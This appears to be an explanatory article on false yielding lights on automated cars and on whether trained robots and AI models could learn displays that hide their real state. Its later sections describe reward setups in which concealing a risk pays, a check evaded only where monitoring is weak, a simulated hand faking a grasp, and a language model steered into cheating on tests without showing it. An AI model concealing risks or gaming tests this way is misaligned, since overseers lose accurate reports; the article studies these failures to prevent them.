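The first time the light was wrong, 19 of 53 people (36%) were on the road when the car passed. In the 12 earlier crossings where the car drove past with its light off, the same people were on the road only 4 times out of 636, so they were evidently not careless about cars in general. On the crossing with the wrong light, almost everyone stopped at the kerb first, and those who stepped out did so right after the light came on.

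The car would have hit only some of the 19 people. It was 1.9 metres wide and the lane was 4.2 metres, so somebody just off the kerb would have felt it go by. The car ran into those who were more than a metre into the road.

The 36% figure excludes seven of the original 60 participants. They had been on the road, or already across it, at more than six of the 18 crossings where the car didn't stop, and some had let the car run them over. The researchers excluded them because people don't walk into cars like that in real traffic. They report that the results were generally the same with all 60 included.

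The researchers had expected the false signal to mislead more people in the early-light group, who were used to seeing the light on a car still going at full speed. People in the late-light group had seen that only once, during practice. In the main experiment, their light had always come on when the car was already slowing, so a light on a car at full speed should have looked odd to them. But about the same share of each group was on the road (10 of 28 people in the early-light group and 9 of 25 in the late-light group). Perhaps the late-light group couldn't tell a car at full speed from one that had started slowing, because one second of braking took only about 8 to 11 km/h off the car's speed, which is hard to notice when a car is coming towards you.

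At the second false signal, only five people were on the road, all from the late-light group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that people with an early light had learned to check that the car was slowing, because they could wait a moment and still cross early. People with a late light lost most of the benefit if they waited to check. The researchers call this explanation speculation, and five people are too few to support a much stronger claim.

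### Was it reasonable to step out?

Before the first false signal, participants had seen the light come on 18 times in the main experiment, and the car had yielded every time. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next signal is false is to begin by treating every possible rate of false signals, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. If $f$ is the rate of false signals, the chance of seeing $n$ true ones in a row is $(1-f)^n$, so each true signal makes high values of $f$ less plausible. Averaging over all values of $f$ gives

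$$P(\text{next signal is false}) = \frac{\int_0^1 f(1-f)^n\,df}{\int_0^1 (1-f)^n\,df} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

With $n = 18$, the chance is 1 in 20. Participants had also seen one true signal in a practice session, and counting it makes the chance 1 in 21.

By the earlier estimate, a pedestrian on a real road should step out only if the car is at least 99.9% certain to stop. Eighteen true signals in a row justify only 95% certainty, which is far too little. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 in a row, or about 16 months for somebody who met two such cars a day.

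Participants had more evidence than the 18 signals, because the researchers had also told them what the light meant. Trusting such a statement is like having already seen a number of true signals. If people gave the statement the weight of 100 signals, the chance of a false signal would fall to 1 in 120, which is still about eight times too high.

These calculations assume a car that can hurt somebody. The virtual car couldn't, and participants received £10 whatever happened, so it was reasonable for them to step out based only on the light. That doesn't make it reasonable on a real street, where a pedestrian also has a better choice than obeying or ignoring the light.

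The better choice is to wait and watch the car. Two seconds after the false signal, the car was about 11 metres away and still at full speed. If it had started braking when the light came on, at the harder of the two rates in the experiment, it would have been 17 metres away and lost nearly half its speed. A pedestrian who waited that long could probably have told the difference, and a car that wasn't stopping would have passed in another second.

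### After the false signal

Participants' trust in the car fell to about 2 out of 10 at the false signals and recovered at the next crossings, though not completely. In the block after the first false signal, the early-light group reported less trust than in the block before. The late-light group's drop in trust was small enough to be chance, but both groups stepped into the road later than they had before.

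A quick recovery looks like a failure to learn, but the formula gives a similar result. Once a false signal has occurred, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{\text{false signals seen} + 1}{\text{all signals seen} + 2}$$

which is 2 in 21, or 9.5%, straight after the first false signal. After the six true signals in the next block it is 2 in 27, or 7.4%. Somebody who reasoned this way would end up only slightly more suspicious than at the start, when the figure was 5%. The trouble is that the light alone wasn't good enough evidence at any of these figures.

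The formula also treats each signal as independent of the last. This suits an experiment with two planned, isolated errors, but real faults often persist. If a software error makes a car's light come on falsely, it will probably do so again until somebody fixes it, so a pedestrian who meets the same car the next day should be far more suspicious than the formula implies.

Holländer and colleagues found the same quick recovery in a smaller virtual-reality experiment. The car showed a green person if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was going to drive on, and the researchers explained both symbols beforehand. Eighteen people made 12 crossings each. For nine of them, the display was wrong at the ninth crossing. Their trust fell sharply then and was back up at the tenth.

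All nine people waited at the false display. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Kaleefathullah and colleagues, because the display was wrong in two different ways. For about half of the nine, the yellow hand appeared on a car that stopped, so the error only delayed them. The other four or five saw the green person on a car that kept going. Even if each of them had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would be an 11% to 17% chance that they would all wait.

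The people who saw the yellow hand trusted the display over the car, since they didn't cross even though the car had come to a complete stop. Those who saw the green person must have trusted the car over the display, or at least hesitated. A simple explanation for both is that people wanted the display to match what the car was doing before they crossed.

One of the paper's statistical arguments doesn't work. Holländer and colleagues conclude that a single malfunction severely affects perceived safety and confidence in the car, because the two groups' ratings of both differed reliably over all 12 crossings. But the group that saw the false display gave the *higher* ratings (4.31 against 3.88 out of 5 for safety). The drop at the ninth crossing is much better evidence of an effect.

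After the experiment, seven of the nine people who had seen the false display said the car had behaved as they expected. This is perhaps more worrying than the ratings, because a company that relied on the public to report faulty displays might hear about very few of them.

More frequent errors do more lasting damage to trust. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, showed 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 people aged 65 to 77 videos of a car in a car park. A steady strip of light in the windscreen meant only that the car was driving itself, and a light sweeping from side to side meant it would let the person cross. The signals were all true in the first 18 videos, and six were false in the next 18.

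| Average rating | At the start | After true signals only | After some false signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | Not asked | 5.69 | 4.22 |

Trust ended up lower than it started, but people still rated the light as fairly useful after it had been wrong a third of the time.

The older group gave higher ratings for trust (5.17 against 4.29 on average), usefulness and safety. Hensch and colleagues see a tendency towards overreliance, which is a reasonable concern because older people take longer to get out of the way and suffer worse injuries. The evidence for overreliance is mixed. Older people's ratings of usefulness fell less after the false signals than younger people's did, but there was no reliable difference in how far their trust fell. Older people may simply give higher ratings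 in general. The study measured opinions, not crossings, so it doesn't show whether an older pedestrian would be more likely to step out.

Half of the false signals in those videos were also harmless, because the light signaled that the person could cross while the car drove straight past the spot. In the dangerous ones, the light stayed steady while the car turned into the person's path. People may have rated the display lower mainly because of the dangerous signals.

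### A car that slows for something else

A working display can still give a pedestrian a false yielding signal. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might signal because it is stopping for another pedestrian further down the road.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested a common version of this problem. Thirty people wearing virtual-reality headsets stood beside a road with a red traffic light 34 metres to their left. Two cars approached from the right, three seconds apart, and each person was to cross between them if it felt comfortable. The second car always slowed down. At 24 of every 30 crossings, it was yielding to the pedestrian. At the other six, it was joining the queue at the traffic light and would drive through the place where people crossed.

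Each person did one block of 30 crossings with no signal, one with a slowly pulsing band of cyan light and one with flashing headlights. The signal came on whenever the second car began to slow, whatever the reason. Nobody explained what either signal meant. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to let somebody go first, though, even if the Highway Code doesn't allow it.

Many people crossed as soon as the first car had passed, and many others waited until the second had almost stopped. The crossings in between are the most informative, because the second car was then 6 to 39 metres away and it was still unclear whether it would yield. The table covers 29 people, since the researchers excluded one whom the car had hit at 17 of the 18 crossings where it didn't yield.

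| Signal | Crossed in between, car yielding | Crossed in between, car slowing for the traffic light | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Light band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

People could partly tell the two situations apart from the car's movement, even with no signal. The headlights made them more willing to cross in both. When the car had headlights and was slowing for the traffic light, 11 of the 174 crossings (about 6%) ended in a collision.

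The headlights always indicated braking correctly, but they misled people who took them to mean "I'm letting you go". A designer could therefore wire a signal to the brakes, test it thoroughly and find it always accurate, and it would still lead some pedestrians into the car's path. Signalling "braking for you" is much harder, because whether it is true depends on the car's plan and on which person is looking.

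The 14 collisions involved only five people. Most participants were never hit, so the average risk is a poor guide to any one person's risk. Nine of the 11 headlight collisions happened the first or second time in a block that the car failed to yield. People seem to have learned from these encounters, because they later waited longer before crossing in front of a yielding car with flashing headlights. When the car was heading for the queue, over time they either crossed promptly or did not cross.

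That is encouraging, but people learned quickly because one signal in five was misleading. Where false signals are rare, people get little practice in doubting them. Lee and colleagues mention a study by Sheppard and colleagues suggesting a similar pattern on real roads: drivers in Malaysia, where indicators are less reliable, judge what another car will do more from its movement, while British drivers depend heavily on the indicator.

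Even rare errors can endanger people every day if a fleet is large enough. Suppose one yielding signal in 10,000 is false, and a third of the pedestrians who see a false signal step into the road. A fleet that signalled 300,000 times a day would then put someone in front of a moving car ten times a day. Automatic emergency braking would prevent some of the collisions, if the car detected the person early enough.

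### A true signal on the wrong car

On a road with more than one lane, a car's display can be correct about that car and still mislead pedestrians. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed two lanes of slow virtual traffic while a headset tracked their eyes. In the relevant crossings, cars in one lane yielded and cars in the other didn't. Some cars displayed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had no display.

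When only the cars in the far lane yielded and had a display, the word "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 people (53%), while "Braking" misled five (11%). The far-lane cars were in fact yielding, but people first had to cross the near lane, where the cars were not yielding.

People count as "misled" here if they spent too little time looking at the moving cars and waiting for them, compared with crossings where the yielding cars had no display. This doesn't mean that a car hit them, but the measure does seem to capture real danger. In the paper's statistical model, people misled by the far lane had about five times the odds of a close call in the near lane, meaning that a car reached the spot less than 1.5 seconds after they had left it.

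"Walk" probably misled more participants than "Braking" because it tells pedestrians to cross the whole road, when the message is reliable only for the car's own lane. "Braking" describes only what that car is doing, so pedestrians still have to check the others. Participants nevertheless rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions, so a company that chose its display by asking people which they liked would pick the type that misled more of them in this setup.

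Adding displays to the other lane did not reliably solve the problem. A "Walk" display in the far lane misled only four people when the near-lane cars showed "Driving", but 21 when they showed "Stop", perhaps because "Walk" and "Stop" then appeared together and neither indicated which lane it applied to. Descriptions are also not always safer, because when the near lane yielded instead and cars in both lanes had displays, "Braking" misled about 30% of people and "Walk" only 4%.

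People also waited longest when cars in both lanes had displays. They waited 11.7 seconds on average when no car had a display, 7.6 to 9.5 seconds when cars in one lane had one, and 13.4 to 15 seconds when cars in both lanes did.

### Do people watch the light or the car?

Much of the research on pedestrians suggests that a false light should have little effect. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite five earlier studies, by Clamann, Moore and others, to support the view that people decide whether to cross mainly by a car's speed and distance. In the Nottingham experiment by Large and colleagues, most people waiting to cross decided to go without noticing the display.

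The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Dey and colleagues (2020) with a real car, described in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022). When the car's movement contradicted its light, people's willingness to cross depended mainly on the movement.

By contrast, in Lau and colleagues' own online experiment with 149 people, a moving light that signalled yielding made people feel safer than a steady light or no light, even when the vehicle didn't yield. People who feel safe won't necessarily step out, but feeling safe could put them at risk when the vehicle isn't going to stop.

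Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. One is whether people noticed the light, since a light they don't notice can't mislead or help them. In pilot tests, some of Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants overlooked the light band, so the researchers made it brighter. In Nottingham, nobody had brightened the display or told pedestrians to expect one.

To be misled by a light, people also have to know what it means. Lee and colleagues did not explain their cyan band, and it had little effect on when people crossed. Kaleefathullah and colleagues explained a similar band, and more than a third of people relied on it and stepped into the road. Flashing headlights needed no explanation because people already knew them from ordinary traffic. If this is right, false displays will become more dangerous as the public learns to read them.

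Timing probably matters as well. A car 38 metres away that has just begun to brake looks much like one that hasn't, so the light is the only clear information. A few seconds later the movement is obvious. Researchers who ask people about a nearby car will therefore tend to find that they rely on its movement, while researchers who record when people leave the kerb may find that they relied on the light.

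Both claims can be true of the same group of people. At the first false signal, 34 of 53 participants were not on the road when the car passed, so it is fair to say that most pedestrians relied on the car's movement. The 19 who were on the road matter more for safety, but an average across participants would hide them, just as the average in the traffic-light experiment hides the five people who had all the collisions.

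An experiment could separate these explanations fairly easily. Researchers could show four groups the same false signal, varying whether the light is dim or bright and whether people are told what it means. If people must both notice and understand the signal for it to affect them, only the group with a bright light and an explanation should step out in large numbers.

### What a simulator leaves out

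Nobody can ethically show pedestrians a false "I'm stopping" on a real road, so nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, headsets and videos. The lack of danger probably makes people bolder. The researchers excluded the participants who kept walking into the car, but others may have been a little careless without being excluded.

Other features of a simulator could hide risks. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants had only one car to watch and nothing else to do, while a real pedestrian may be talking, looking at a phone or minding a child. Their simulator also had no sound, so people couldn't hear whether the car was slowing. Holländer and colleagues' participants could take only a few steps before reaching the end of the tracked area, and some were afraid of walking into the wall, which may have made them more cautious.

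The participants were mostly young adults, and they met the same car dozens of times in an hour. The 36% figure is therefore good evidence that a clear, familiar signal can draw people in front of a moving car, but it is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in a city.

Robotaxi companies could produce a better estimate without deceiving anybody. Their cars already track the people around them, and the cars sometimes slow for reasons unrelated to the person at the kerb. A company could count how often pedestrians step out after a yielding signal but before the car has visibly slowed, and compare this with similar encounters without a signal.

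## Could a robot learn to show one thing and do another?

In the experiments with false signals, researchers made the display wrong on purpose. At Three Mile Island, the lamp was wrong because of what engineers connected it to. If a display is the output of a trained network, training alone could make it false, without a fault or a deliberate lie by a programmer. This can happen through drift or concealment.

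A robot's display drifts from its actions when developers train the two on different goals and nothing in the training keeps them consistent. Suppose one network drives a hospital robot, and a second, smaller network takes the first one's activations as input and switches on a "blocked" light. The developers retrain the driving network to move more smoothly but leave the light's network unchanged. The activations that once accompanied a blocked path now also occur when the robot slows for a corner, so the light comes on at corners. It also sometimes stays off when a cart is in the way.

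A robot can learn to show one thing and do another through reinforcement learning, in which software gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If training also adjusts the display, and false displays lead to higher scores than true ones, false displays will become more common. The robot doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone or know that somebody is watching.

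The pattern of errors can help an engineer tell drift from concealment. Drift tends to produce both false alarms and missed warnings, wherever the two networks disagree, while concealment produces errors mainly where a true display would have reduced the robot's reward. If 49 out of 50 errors are missed warnings, and a nurse stood within reach of the stop button each time, the engineer should suspect concealment. This isn't proof, because drift can also produce mostly one kind of error.

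### A case where hiding a risk pays

Suppose a robot is carrying a tray of glass vials and its sensors show that its grip is slipping. If it displays a warning, a nurse stops it and it gets a reward of 0. If it displays "all well", she lets it continue. It then delivers the tray 80% of the time, for a reward of 1, and drops it 20% of the time, at a cost of $c$. Its average reward for the false display is

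$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times c$$

This is above 0 whenever $c$ is below 4, so concealment then scores higher than an honest warning. With $c = 2$, a hundred false displays earn 80 for the deliveries and lose 40 for the accidents, an average of 0.4 per run, while a hundred honest warnings earn nothing. The robot only has to try both displays often enough during training for the difference to show up in its scores.

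The developers choose the penalty $c$, and it can be lower than the actual harm. If a dropped tray harms the hospital as much as ten deliveries help it, each false display leaves the hospital 1.2 worse off on average (0.8 − 2), even though it raises the robot's score. If a simulator counts a dropped tray only as an unfinished delivery, $c$ is 0 and the false display earns 0.8.

The nurse is right to stop the robot after a warning only if an accident would be a loss of more than 4 to her. So in this example, the robot gains from concealment only because its reward includes a smaller loss for an accident than the nurse would suffer.

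Developers could also penalise false displays. Suppose they compare the display with the robot's log, catch half of all mismatches and subtract 1 for each one they catch. With $c = 2$, a false display now earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the honest warning earns more. The penalty times the chance of catching a mismatch has to be more than 0.4, so if the check caught only one mismatch in ten, the penalty would have to be above 4.

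An average detection rate can hide places where false displays are rewarded. Suppose a robot trains equally in the laboratory and on the wards, and a check catches 90% of mismatches in the laboratory but 10% on the wards. The check catches half overall, but a false display earns −0.5 in the laboratory and +0.3 on the wards. A network that can tell the two places apart from its camera images could learn to give false displays only on the wards.

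Another option is to give the robot some credit when a nurse stops it after a warning. With a credit of 0.5, an honest warning earns more than the false display's 0.4. When the grip is secure, a delivery still earns 1, so a false warning would earn less. This works without detecting false displays, but the developers have to know how often a robot with a slipping grip succeeds. If it actually succeeded 95% of the time, the false display would earn 0.85 and the credit would be too small.

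### Costless signals and different interests

Economists have studied a general version of this problem. In the model of Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They looked for equilibria, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and found that the signal then tells the receiver only which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in a proof but confirmed the theorem.)

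Suppose a robot estimates the risk of each job on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a nurse decides how closely to supervise. The best level of supervision for the nurse equals the risk, but the robot's reward is highest at a level 0.1 lower, because supervision slows it down. Each side's payoff falls by the square of the distance between the actual level and its own best level.

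Exact, honest reporting can't last here. If the nurse believed the displayed figure, the robot would get more reward by showing one 0.1 too low. If she learned to add 0.1, it would get more reward by showing an even lower figure.

A display with two levels can stay reliable if it shows "low" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for risks above it. The nurse responds to each level with the average risk for its range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". When the risk is exactly 0.7, the response that is best for the robot is 0.6. This is halfway between the nurse's two responses, so the robot gets the same reward for showing either level. Below 0.7 it gets more reward for showing "low", and above 0.7 for showing "high", so it has no reason to show the wrong level.

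If $b$ is the gap between the two best levels, the largest possible number of ranges is the largest whole number $N$ for which

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

A gap of 0.01 allows seven ranges, a gap of 0.1 allows two, and a gap of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the nurse learns nothing from the display. This fits Crawford and Sobel's more general finding that signals can carry more information when the two sides' preferences are closer. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the sender can reveal everything if the two sides share the same interests, but the signal carries no information if their interests are exactly opposed.

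The robot with the vials is close to the bad extreme, because it earns more when the nurse lets it continue, whether or not its grip is slipping. Suppose the grip slips on 10% of runs, the nurse loses 10 in each accident, and the light always shows "all well". If she lets every run continue, she gains an average of 0.78 per run, compared with 0.9 with an accurate light. She is still better off using the robot than stopping it, and 98% of runs end without an accident, so she may never find out that the light is useless.

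If the grip slipped on 60% of runs, an uninformative light would lower the robot's score too. The nurse would do best to stop every run, so both would score 0, whereas an accurate light would give each of them 0.4. But training may not make the light accurate again, because the robot still scores higher with a false display on any single run where the nurse trusts the light.

The theory assumes that both sides respond as well as possible. A hospital visitor who meets the robot once can't do that, so people may trust a misleading light for longer than the model predicts. The theory also assumes that false signals carry no penalty, which is no longer true if the robot is penalized for mismatches. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes lying without penalty and a complete inability to lie as two ends of a range, and a robot whose display is checked imperfectly falls between them.

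### Evolved robots that gave away food

Robots have developed misleading signals without researchers designing them to. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated small robots in an arena where food and a poison source both glowed red. The robots could tell the two apart only at close range. They gained points for time spent at the food and lost points at the same rate for time spent at the poison.

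Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, and doing so carried no penalty. But only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its place.

A very small neural network set both the robot's movement and its light. The researchers didn't train it with rewards during its lifetime. They used artificial evolution, in which software selected the best 20%, recombined their networks with random changes and built the next generation from them. They did this for 500 generations with 100 colonies at a time, and repeated the whole process 20 times for each of four arrangements:

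| | Software selected the best colonies | Software selected the best individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in a colony were identical | Lights marked the food or the poison, and colonies did better than without lights | Lights marked the food or the poison, and colonies did better |
| Robots in a colony were unrelated | Lights marked the food or the poison, and colonies did better | Lights came on away from the food, and colonies did worse than without lights |

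Unrelated robots competed as individuals only in the bottom-right arrangement. There, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 repetitions, and in 17 of those repetitions other robots still moved towards blue light.

Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. At first the robots lit up at random. As they got better at finding food, they crowded around it, so blue light was brightest there and approaching the light helped other robots find food. Once robots followed the light, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food. If this is right, the light could mislead only because it had first been useful. The robots' attraction to blue light weakened in the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the light had become a poor guide.

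These networks had only 30 connections, running straight from the sensors to the wheels and the light, so they could hardly have represented what another robot believed. According to *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behaviour, the experiment suggests that behaviour that works as deception can emerge in simple systems. The team also put evolved networks into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

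In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) measured how well the direction of blue light predicted the direction of food among competing robots, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell steeply until about generation 46 as the robots increasingly kept their lights off near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, and 11.2% lit up there more than half the time.

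The light never stopped giving some information about where the food was. As it became a poorer guide to food, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up beside the food lost less by doing so. This weakened the pressure to hide information, and the light remained just useful enough for robots to stay slightly attracted to it.

In this second experiment, the robots misled one another mainly by leaving a light off. The equivalent on a hospital robot would be a warning that rarely comes on.

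Robots that compete for food are a loose analogy for a robot and a nurse, since the nurse isn't competing for the robot's reward. The other three arrangements are at least as informative, because robots with the same bodies and lights evolved useful signals wherever their interests overlapped more, roughly as the economic theory predicts.

### Motion that reveals or hides a goal

A robot's movement can also act as a display. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, worked out how a robot arm can move so that a person quickly sees which object it is reaching for. They assume that an onlooker expects the arm to move efficiently. Leaving out terms that are the same for every goal, the onlooker's belief that the goal is $G$ is

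$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto e^{V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}\,P(G)$$

$V_G(S)$ is the lowest cost of getting from the start $S$ to the goal, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost from the arm's current position $Q$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. So the belief grows as the arm progresses towards that goal.

Suppose two bottles seem equally likely targets, and the cost of reaching either from the start is 4. After a second, the remaining cost is 2 for the left bottle and 3 for the right. The odds are then $e^2$ to $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, so the onlooker should be about 73% sure that the arm is going for the left bottle.

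The legibility score averages this probability for the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger early on, so the score is higher for a path that reveals the goal sooner. To raise the score, the planner bends the path away from the other bottle. In a test with 297 usable responses, a moderate bend made a moving dot's goal easier to predict, but larger bends brought no further benefit. In a follow-up, 90 people were less confident about an extreme path than a moderate one.

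Hiding the goal requires only a small change to the calculation. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, had the planner choose the path $\xi$ that makes the true goal look as unlikely as possible:

$$\min_{\xi} \int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\, dt$$

A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles can mislead an onlooker by exaggerating its movement towards the other. A robot that can work out how to make its goal clear can use the same model of the onlooker to work out how to hide it. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a planner with adjustable legibility, meaning how clearly the robot's movement reveals its goal. The planner has so far been tested only on simulated reaching.

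Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against a real robot arm in which they had to grab the bottle it was reaching for. After two straightforward rounds, the arm misled them. Seven thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Three of the other five attributed the movement to the arm's mechanics, including one who thought it had to stretch out that way. Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell across the group. The group was small, but the result suggests that some people will mistake a deceptive signal for a quirk of the machine and have no reason to report it.

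The team then tested repeated deception with 51 people who each watched six movements. The exaggerated path fooled everyone the first time, but far fewer people by the sixth. Once people realize that a signal is always false, they can reverse it and learn as much as they would from a true one. A strategy that misled people the first time and then chose a false or a clear path with equal probability fooled more people overall.

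If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the robot's best strategy is to give a correct signal half the time and a misleading one the other half. This amounts to babble, because the signal then gives no information about which of two bottles is the goal. But people kept following it, presumably because they had seen it turn out to be right. A display that sometimes misleads may therefore do more damage than one that always misleads.

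### A simulated hand that only appeared to grasp

The evolved lights came from selection and the deceptive paths from deliberate design. The closest example of concealment through reward learning comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes work with DeepMind. The team wanted to train simulated robots on tasks that are hard to define in code:

1. The robot starts by moving at random.
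2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one that looks closer to the goal.
3. Software builds a model of reward that best explains the person's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the robot to score highly on that model, and the person then compares new clips.

This taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 such judgments, which took a person less than an hour. But another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, put its hand between the object and the camera, so it seemed to be holding the object. The reward depended on what the evaluator saw, so the robot could earn as much by convincingly appearing to grasp the object as by grasping it.

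The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In the tray example, this would be like raising the chance of catching a false display. The lines dealt with this trick but wouldn't necessarily expose another that looked right even with them in place.

This is better evidence of concealment than motion designed to deceive, because nobody had asked the robot to mislead anyone. But it is a single anecdote from a simulation, with no figure for how often it happened. It also involved the robot's hand rather than a status display. The hand misled the person scoring the robot, whereas a false light would mislead someone who had to decide whether to stop it.

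Researchers have also rewarded robots and software agents for deceiving. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, calls this deceptive reinforcement learning and cites an experiment in which the learned strategies fooled both human evaluators and algorithms. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to plan paths that hide their destination from an observer that also learns. This work shows that agents can learn to mislead effectively when rewarded for it, but not that they would learn to do so from an ordinary reward for finishing a task.

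### Recent cases from AI agents and language models

AI agents can also pretend to do one thing while doing another, without any special training. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a hidden-role game in Minecraft, with six crew members and two imposters in each match. The crew had to finish small tasks while the imposters secretly eliminated crew members. Imposters pretended to work at task stations, stalked victims, and fled after a kill.

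Each imposter also wrote a note, hidden from the other players, about the purpose of certain actions. The researchers used these notes to label the deception, because pretending to work can look just like working. When they compared models, imitating an ordinary crew member separated winners from losers more clearly than any other kind of deception. But the rules made deception the way to win, so the false displays came from an assigned role rather than from a reward that went wrong in training.

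In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how an internal state can affect a language model's behaviour without showing in what the model writes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave a direction in the activations for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

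They then pushed the model's activations along these directions while it worked on seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. It cheated about 5% of the time when pushed away from "desperate" and about 70% when pushed towards it by the same amount. This comparison doesn't include the rate without a push, but on one task where they report it, the model cheated 30% of the time without a push and every time with a moderate one.

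Pushing a model towards "desperate" made it cheat more, but in the example shown, its text contains no clear sign of desperation. Suppressing "calm" also made the model cheat more, but its text filled with capital letters and interruptions. A status display based on the model's tone would therefore have missed the first change and caught the second.

The researchers caused this mismatch by changing the activations, so their result doesn't show that training produces one. They warn, though they didn't test it, that training a model not to express negative emotions might leave the internal states in place and teach the model to conceal them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. Similarly, a model's written reasoning can stop reflecting what the model does if training rewards how the reasoning looks.

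### Has this happened on a robot in use?

No deployed robot's status display is publicly known to have learned to mislead people. The nearest examples differ in what produced the misleading signal:

| Study | Misleading signal | What produced it | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floreano and colleagues | Light on away from food | Selection for finding food | Simulation, then copied to real robots |
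| Mitri and colleagues | Light off near food | Selection for finding food | Simulation |
| Dragan and colleagues | Arm moves towards the wrong bottle | Design | Yes |
| OpenAI | Hand appears to grasp | Reward learning from human approval | Simulation |
| Ahn and colleagues | Agent pretends to work | Assigned role | Minecraft |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Text stays calm while the model cheats | Researchers changed the activations | No, a language model |

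One likely reason no case is known is that many robots still control their lights with hand-written rules, which reward-based training can't change. Another is that a misleading display would be hard to discover, because someone would have to compare it with the robot's logs, which people outside the company usually can't see.

The risk would be highest if the robot learned from its daily work, training adjusted its display along with its other outputs, and fewer interruptions counted as better performance. Each of these design choices is reasonable on its own, but a company might not realise that together they reward the robot for keeping its warnings off.

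### Keeping the display out of the reward

The most obvious remedy is to keep the display from affecting the robot's score in training. Sofroniew and colleagues are wary of directly rewarding or punishing a model's emotional expression because this could teach it concealment, and the same caution makes sense for a robot's lights. For example, training a robot on visitors' ratings would reward it for looking reassuring.

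The task reward can influence the display even when the reward formula leaves it out. In the tray example, the formula counts only deliveries and accidents, but the light affects what the nurse does, and she affects the deliveries. To prevent this influence, developers can train the robot without anyone who reacts to the display, or use the task reward to adjust only the part of the network that controls movement.

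With both methods, the display can gradually stop matching the robot's state. If the light's part of the network shares earlier layers with the movement part, each round of training on the task changes the numbers the light depends on. Developers therefore have to train the light separately to match the robot's recorded state, and repeat this whenever they change the controller. They also need correct records to train it on, which are easy to get for "moving" but hard for "unsure".

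### Fixing the readout

Developers can also freeze the rule that turns internal values into a signal, so that training can't adjust it. This is largely effective for a hand-written program. If fixed code controls the "blocked" light using a distance sensor, training the wheel controller can't change what the light means.

In a robot with a learned controller, retraining can change the activations that a status light depends on, even if the rule for the light is frozen. Suppose the light comes on when a certain activation exceeds 0.5. If a slipping grip produces 0.8 before retraining and 0.4 afterwards, the light no longer warns of it. This could be harmless drift. If the light still affected the reward during training, it could also be concealment, because lowering the activation would have kept the nurse from stopping the robot.

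Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion directions on Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, so they had to assume that the directions kept their meaning. The readings before and after had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones, which gives the assumption some support. But the agreement was weaker on the difficult prompts, and a robot's warning light matters most in unusual situations.

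### An independent monitor

An independent monitor is a separate system that estimates the robot's state and compares it with the display. It could use its own camera or read the controller's activations. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using their emotion directions this way, so that a strong reading for "desperate" would trigger extra checks or human review.

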